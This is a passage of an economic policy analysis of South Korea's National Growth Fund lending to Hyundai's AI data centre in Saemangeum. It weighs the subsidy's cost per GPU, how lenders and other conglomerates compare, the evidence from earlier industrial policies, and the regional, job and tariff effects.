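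| Extra GPUs because of the fund | Cost per extra GPU, one-point discount (million won) | Cost per extra GPU, four-point discount (million won) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4,300 | 7 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 120 |

Each GPU costs about 110 million won, including its share of the other equipment. In the middle row, the public pays 6% to 25% of that for each additional GPU, provided the fund's shares earn a normal return. That could be a reasonable price if Hyundai's driving and robot software helps suppliers and other South Korean companies. But Hyundai will keep most of the benefit, and in the bottom row the public could pay more than the full cost of each additional GPU.

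### What Naver and GS add

The government's best evidence that lenders are nervous is Naver's data centre in Sejong. Expanding it to about 100,000 GPUs is to cost $10 billion. Nvidia plans to invest $1 billion, and Brookfield, a global asset manager, has been discussing up to $9 billion of financing. *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders* (Choi, 2026) reports that the first 12-week negotiating period was due to end on 14 October without a final structure. An industry source told Choi that lenders still had questions about "real demand for AI data centers and GPUs".

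Hyundai's deal is less risky for lenders than Naver's because HMG AI Factory already has its tenants, so lenders need only judge whether Hyundai Motor and Kia will sign a long lease. Naver has to convince lenders that it will get enough work to keep 100,000 GPUs busy. Brookfield's financing would also be almost seven times the 1.76 trillion won that HMG AI Factory is borrowing.

Private lenders have agreed to provide 763 billion won of that. To replace the fund, they would have needed to find another 1 trillion won, or 200 billion won from each of the country's five big financial groups. The fund's presence may have reassured them, and it certainly should have if their loans rank ahead of the fund's. If all the loans rank equally, the private lenders have accepted the same risk as the fund, and the claim that banks wouldn't lend to this project looks weak.

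A more generous view is that the fund has to lend first because banks, which know how to value an office block, have little experience with five-year-old GPUs. One well-documented deal could teach them. On this view, the fund should be able to take a smaller share of the next such deal and none of the one after that. If it is still supplying 57% of the loans for GPU purchases in 2029, it will have failed to get private lenders to take over.

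GS Group, an energy and retail conglomerate, broke ground on a data centre in Donghae, on the east coast, two days after the Hyundai vote. The first phase will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, 12 times the 100 megawatts that 함 gives for Hyundai's, and should be fully running in 2029, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026). This suggests that a South Korean conglomerate can start an AI project of this size without an investment from the fund like Hyundai's.

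The GS example is only suggestive, because GS hasn't said publicly who will pay for the chips. A data centre's owner can build the halls, sell space and power, and leave customers to supply the GPUs, which are the largest expense in Hyundai's project. President Lee attended the ceremony, and the government has promised GS help with power, water and land. So neither GS nor Naver shows what a company would do without state support.

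### Evidence from earlier programmes

Research on subsidies to large companies is fairly discouraging. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) examined British grants to companies that invested in poorer areas. European Union rules determined which areas qualified, and the study used changes in those rules to separate the effect of the grants from local conditions. A ten-percentage-point increase in the maximum share of a project's cost that a grant could cover raised manufacturing employment by about 10%. All of that increase came from small firms, while large companies took the grants without increasing their activity.

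Lazzarini, Musacchio and colleagues found something similar in Brazil in *What Do State-Owned Development Banks Do?* (2015). They followed 286 listed companies from 2002 to 2009 to see what happened when the state development bank lent to them or bought their shares. The companies' interest costs fell, but they found no consistent effect on investment or performance. The study's design is weaker than the British one, since the bank chose its borrowers and may have helped some of them through bad years. The setting is close to Hyundai's, however, because a state bank provided large companies with both cheap loans and equity investment.

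Cheap credit works better when companies can't borrow enough. In *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?* (2014), Banerjee and Duflo studied about 250 borrowers from one state-owned bank in India, where a 1998 rule change made medium-sized firms eligible for a quota of bank lending. The newly eligible firms borrowed more in total and sold more. If they had already had all the credit they wanted, they would have used the new loans to replace more expensive ones.

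The best counterargument comes from South Korea's own history. From 1973 to 1979, the government steered cheap credit into steel, shipbuilding, machinery and other heavy industries. In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), Nathan Lane compared those industries with the rest of manufacturing before, during and after the programme. The targeted industries grew faster and kept their lead after the support ended, and companies that bought their products also gained. The commission can therefore cite a real success. But South Korean companies in 1973 had few other sources of long-term money, and Hyundai was a small carmaker that had not yet sold a car of its own design. Hyundai Motor is now much more like the large British and Brazilian companies than the company it was then.

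Recent South Korean programmes looked worse in the October audit. Lee Kang-il, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, examined a fund at KAMCO, the state asset manager, that buys the debts of troubled property developments. At 11 of the 15 sites where the fund had bought senior debt, the earlier creditors got all their principal back, 뉴스토마토 reported. Lee worried that the fund had paid too much and moved the creditors' losses to the public. Another lawmaker, Kim Hyung-yeon, found that 37 of 220 companies that had received loans during court-supervised restructuring were in trouble again within five years.

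The KAMCO fund is a more useful comparison than the 17% relapse rate, which is not shocking for companies that had already failed once. The fund shows how a public investor can lose money by accepting a bad price, even if the project survives.

### Large companies and small ones

At the audit, some of the criticism that the fund favours large companies came from the president's own Democratic Party. Park Min-gyu, a party member, compared the private managers chosen by the National Growth Fund with those chosen by the older Korea Fund of Funds, which backs small and young companies. Of the older fund's 60 managers, 42 missed their first deadline for raising money, and 23 still hadn't finished after an extension. The National Growth Fund's managers finished raising theirs in three days. Park blamed the gap on the preferential treatment that regulators give to investors in the new fund.

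The difference is striking, and the explanation is plausible because a bank needs less capital to invest in the National Growth Fund's programmes. But the older fund's managers may have been offering riskier investments, and the stock market was weak by autumn. A comparison with the deadlines managers missed in 2024 and 2025 would show how much of the problem is new.

Hyundai is competing for the fund's loans with other companies, not taking money directly from those managers. Kim Hyung-yeon of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party told the audit that 66 projects that had applied through the ordinary route had waited nearly a year for a decision. Companies recommended by the fund's own group for finding promising firms got decisions quickly.

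The committee approved all 30 investments that came before it, but according to Kim's other figures, KDB had already turned down 122 of the 268 cases it was handling, 115 of them before the company submitted a formal application. No project that passed this preliminary stage had later been rejected. The fund therefore does refuse many projects, but it does so using secret criteria, which for an outsider is better than no selection at all but worse than a strict committee.

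Park Jun-tae of the opposition People Power Party said that some committee members had direct interests in companies the fund was considering. According to 박, Lee Eog-weon replied that the fund had safeguards against such conflicts. The suspicions of favouritism concerned Upstage and FuriosaAI, not Hyundai.

The best defence of lending to a large company is that its suppliers benefit. Thousands of firms make parts for Hyundai and Kia, and they would suffer badly if the group fell behind in self-driving. Going by the announcement, all 20,000 of HMG AI Factory's GPUs are for the group. The fund could have made the benefit to suppliers more certain by requiring the company to rent 5% of the GPUs at cost to suppliers, universities and start-ups. They would then have had 1,000 GPUs to share, half as many as 42dot was using in May.

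### Who chose Saemangeum

The fiercest argument about politics and location is over a plan for Samsung and SK hynix to build 800 trillion won of chip factories near Gwangju, in the south-west. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, told a seminar in April that he wasn't sure chip factories had to go there, and he later looked at investing in Japan. According to a column by 안 (2026), *2036년, 호남에선 반도체가 만들어지고 있을까?*, President Lee then met him and Samsung's Lee Jae-yong privately, and the plan appeared soon afterwards. When the government presented it in June, politicians and environmental groups objected, and the headline on 최 (2026), *서남권 800조 투자?*, called it "arm-twisting" of big companies.

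The south-west, which includes Saemangeum, votes heavily for Lee's Democratic Party, so the suspicion isn't surprising. But the accusation fits Hyundai less well. The company made its commitment four months before the June plan and had been involved in a solar farm in Saemangeum since 2021. The government named Saemangeum a base for physical AI only afterwards, together with Daegu and North Gyeongsang (황, 2026, *'대한민국 대도약 3대 메가 프로젝트', 현대차 새만금 프로젝트 힘!*), which are conservative strongholds. Hyundai's 42 trillion won plan is for the south-east, where conservatives are also strong.

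Politics may still have played a part. Lee had been urging companies to invest outside Seoul, and local politicians keep track of what each region gets. In July, Lee called it "irresponsible" to say that North Jeolla had lost out to Gwangju, and pointed to the size of Hyundai's plan, 세계일보 (2026) reported. Having used the investment to make that argument, he would find it awkward to let it fail. The government has also already spent 17 trillion won on Saemangeum. Kim Min-seok, who leads the Democratic Party's committee on the megaprojects, admitted that people had called the earlier plans "torture by hope".

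Hyundai may also get more help from government grants than from the fund. The government's 2027 budget proposal includes 700 billion won of special grants for companies that make large investments in the regions, and 함 names Hyundai as a likely recipient. The grants don't have to be repaid and can cover up to half of a company's spending on facilities. Half of the data centre's 5.8 trillion won cost would be 2.9 trillion, four times the whole grant budget, so Hyundai will get far less than the maximum. But a grant covering even 1% of the cost would be worth 58 billion won, nearly twice what Hyundai saves from a one-point discount on the fund's loan.

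If the financing is meant to persuade Hyundai to choose Saemangeum over a site near Seoul, ministers should judge it as regional policy. GPUs work equally well anywhere with power and a fast connection, so the region gains only from whatever else the project brings.

### Jobs

Oh Min-kyu, a labour researcher, estimated in 오 (2026), *550조 들여 1700명 고용 창출?*, that the 8.4 gigawatts of data centres planned by Naver, SK and GS would create about 1,700 permanent jobs for 550 trillion won. He started from Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which will cost $50 billion and use 5 gigawatts. Meta expects 7,500 construction workers there at the peak but only 1,000 people once it is running, or 200 per gigawatt. Meta's other large sites need 200 to 300, and the estimate uses the lower rate.

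At the same rates, a 100 MW data centre would have 20 to 30 permanent jobs, though Oh wasn't writing about Hyundai. Smaller sites need more people per megawatt, since even a small one has guards and engineers on every shift. If Hyundai's data centre needed 100 permanent workers, it would cost 58 billion won per permanent job.

The government repeats Hyundai's forecast of 71,000 jobs, but that figure covers the whole Saemangeum plan and includes temporary and indirect work. The robot factory should employ far more people than the data centre, with less than a tenth of the budget. If the government had mainly wanted jobs in North Jeolla, it would have started with the factory.

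Hyundai's supporters can fairly answer that companies don't build AI data centres for the jobs inside them. If the computing helps Hyundai sell better cars, it protects jobs at Hyundai's factories. But most of those factories are in other regions, so this answer strengthens the case for the financing as industrial policy while weakening the case for it as regional development.

### Losses, profits and tariffs

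The public could lose more than half a trillion won if HMG AI Factory failed early without a guarantee from Hyundai. An early failure is unlikely because Hyundai's firms need the chips and can afford the rent, but that is also a reason to doubt that they needed the fund.

The public's share of the profits will be small even if the investment does well. If the fund's 216 billion won of equity earns 8% a year, the annual return would be about 17 billion won, or roughly 330 won (25 cents) for each person in the country. That money would go to the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, and savers who bought into the fund for individuals would get none of it.

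Those savers are losing enthusiasm. The second offering, in October, raised 86.6% of its 600 billion won target in ten business days, according to 위키트리 (2026), although the government was again taking the first losses. 박 (2026), in *넉 달 만에 뒤바뀐 흥행 성적표···국민성장펀드 2차 고전한 이유*, blamed low returns and the long wait to get money out. A weak stock market must also have contributed, since the first offering sold out while shares were doing well. If the public would rather not invest, the claim that it shares the profits is a weak argument for the programme.

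Another risk, which South Korean critics have mostly not discussed, is that the loan could lead to extra US duties. Korea Pro reports that Washington is scrutinising Seoul's support for exports. US law allows extra duties on imports that have benefited from foreign subsidies, and Hyundai will use these chips to develop cars that it sells in the United States. Extra duties over one loan seem unlikely. But Hyundai Motor expects US tariffs to cost it about 4 trillion won this year, and a 1% increase in that bill would be 40 billion won a year, more than the one-point discount on the loan saves it in five years.

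### Figures that would settle the argument

Several of these disputes continue only because nobody has published the relevant number.

| Dispute | Figure that would decide it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Hyundai needed the fund | The number of GPUs, and the dates, in Hyundai's plans without public money | Hyundai |
| How large the subsidy is | The fund's interest rate beside the private lenders' rate | KDB and the lenders |
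| Who bears the losses | The order of repayment and any guarantee | KDB and Hyundai |
| Whether small firms lose out | Refusals and waiting times by company size | KDB |
| Whether North Jeolla benefits | Permanent local jobs and total grants | Hyundai and the province |

The gap between the two interest rates is the most useful figure, and a small gap would weaken much of the criticism. What Hyundai planned to do without the fund would matter more in principle, but a company that wants a cheap loan has an incentive to say it needs one, so only documents from before the talks began would be convincing. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state's auditor, can examine KDB's files even if KDB never publishes them.

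KDB's summary statistics are a poor substitute. Han Chang-min, of the small Social Democratic Party, pointed out that the bank had counted its entire 277.6 trillion won loan book as "productive finance". IBK, the other policy bank, counted only about 11% of its lending that way.

An easy first rule would be to require the fund to publish its loan terms a year after each approval. Companies will object that the terms are commercial secrets, which is a reasonable concern for a few months after a deal, but a year's delay would protect most of the sensitive information. Setting such a rule is becoming more urgent because the fund plans to supply 40 trillion won in 2027, and 이데일리 reported growing calls for it to settle its investment principles before it expands.
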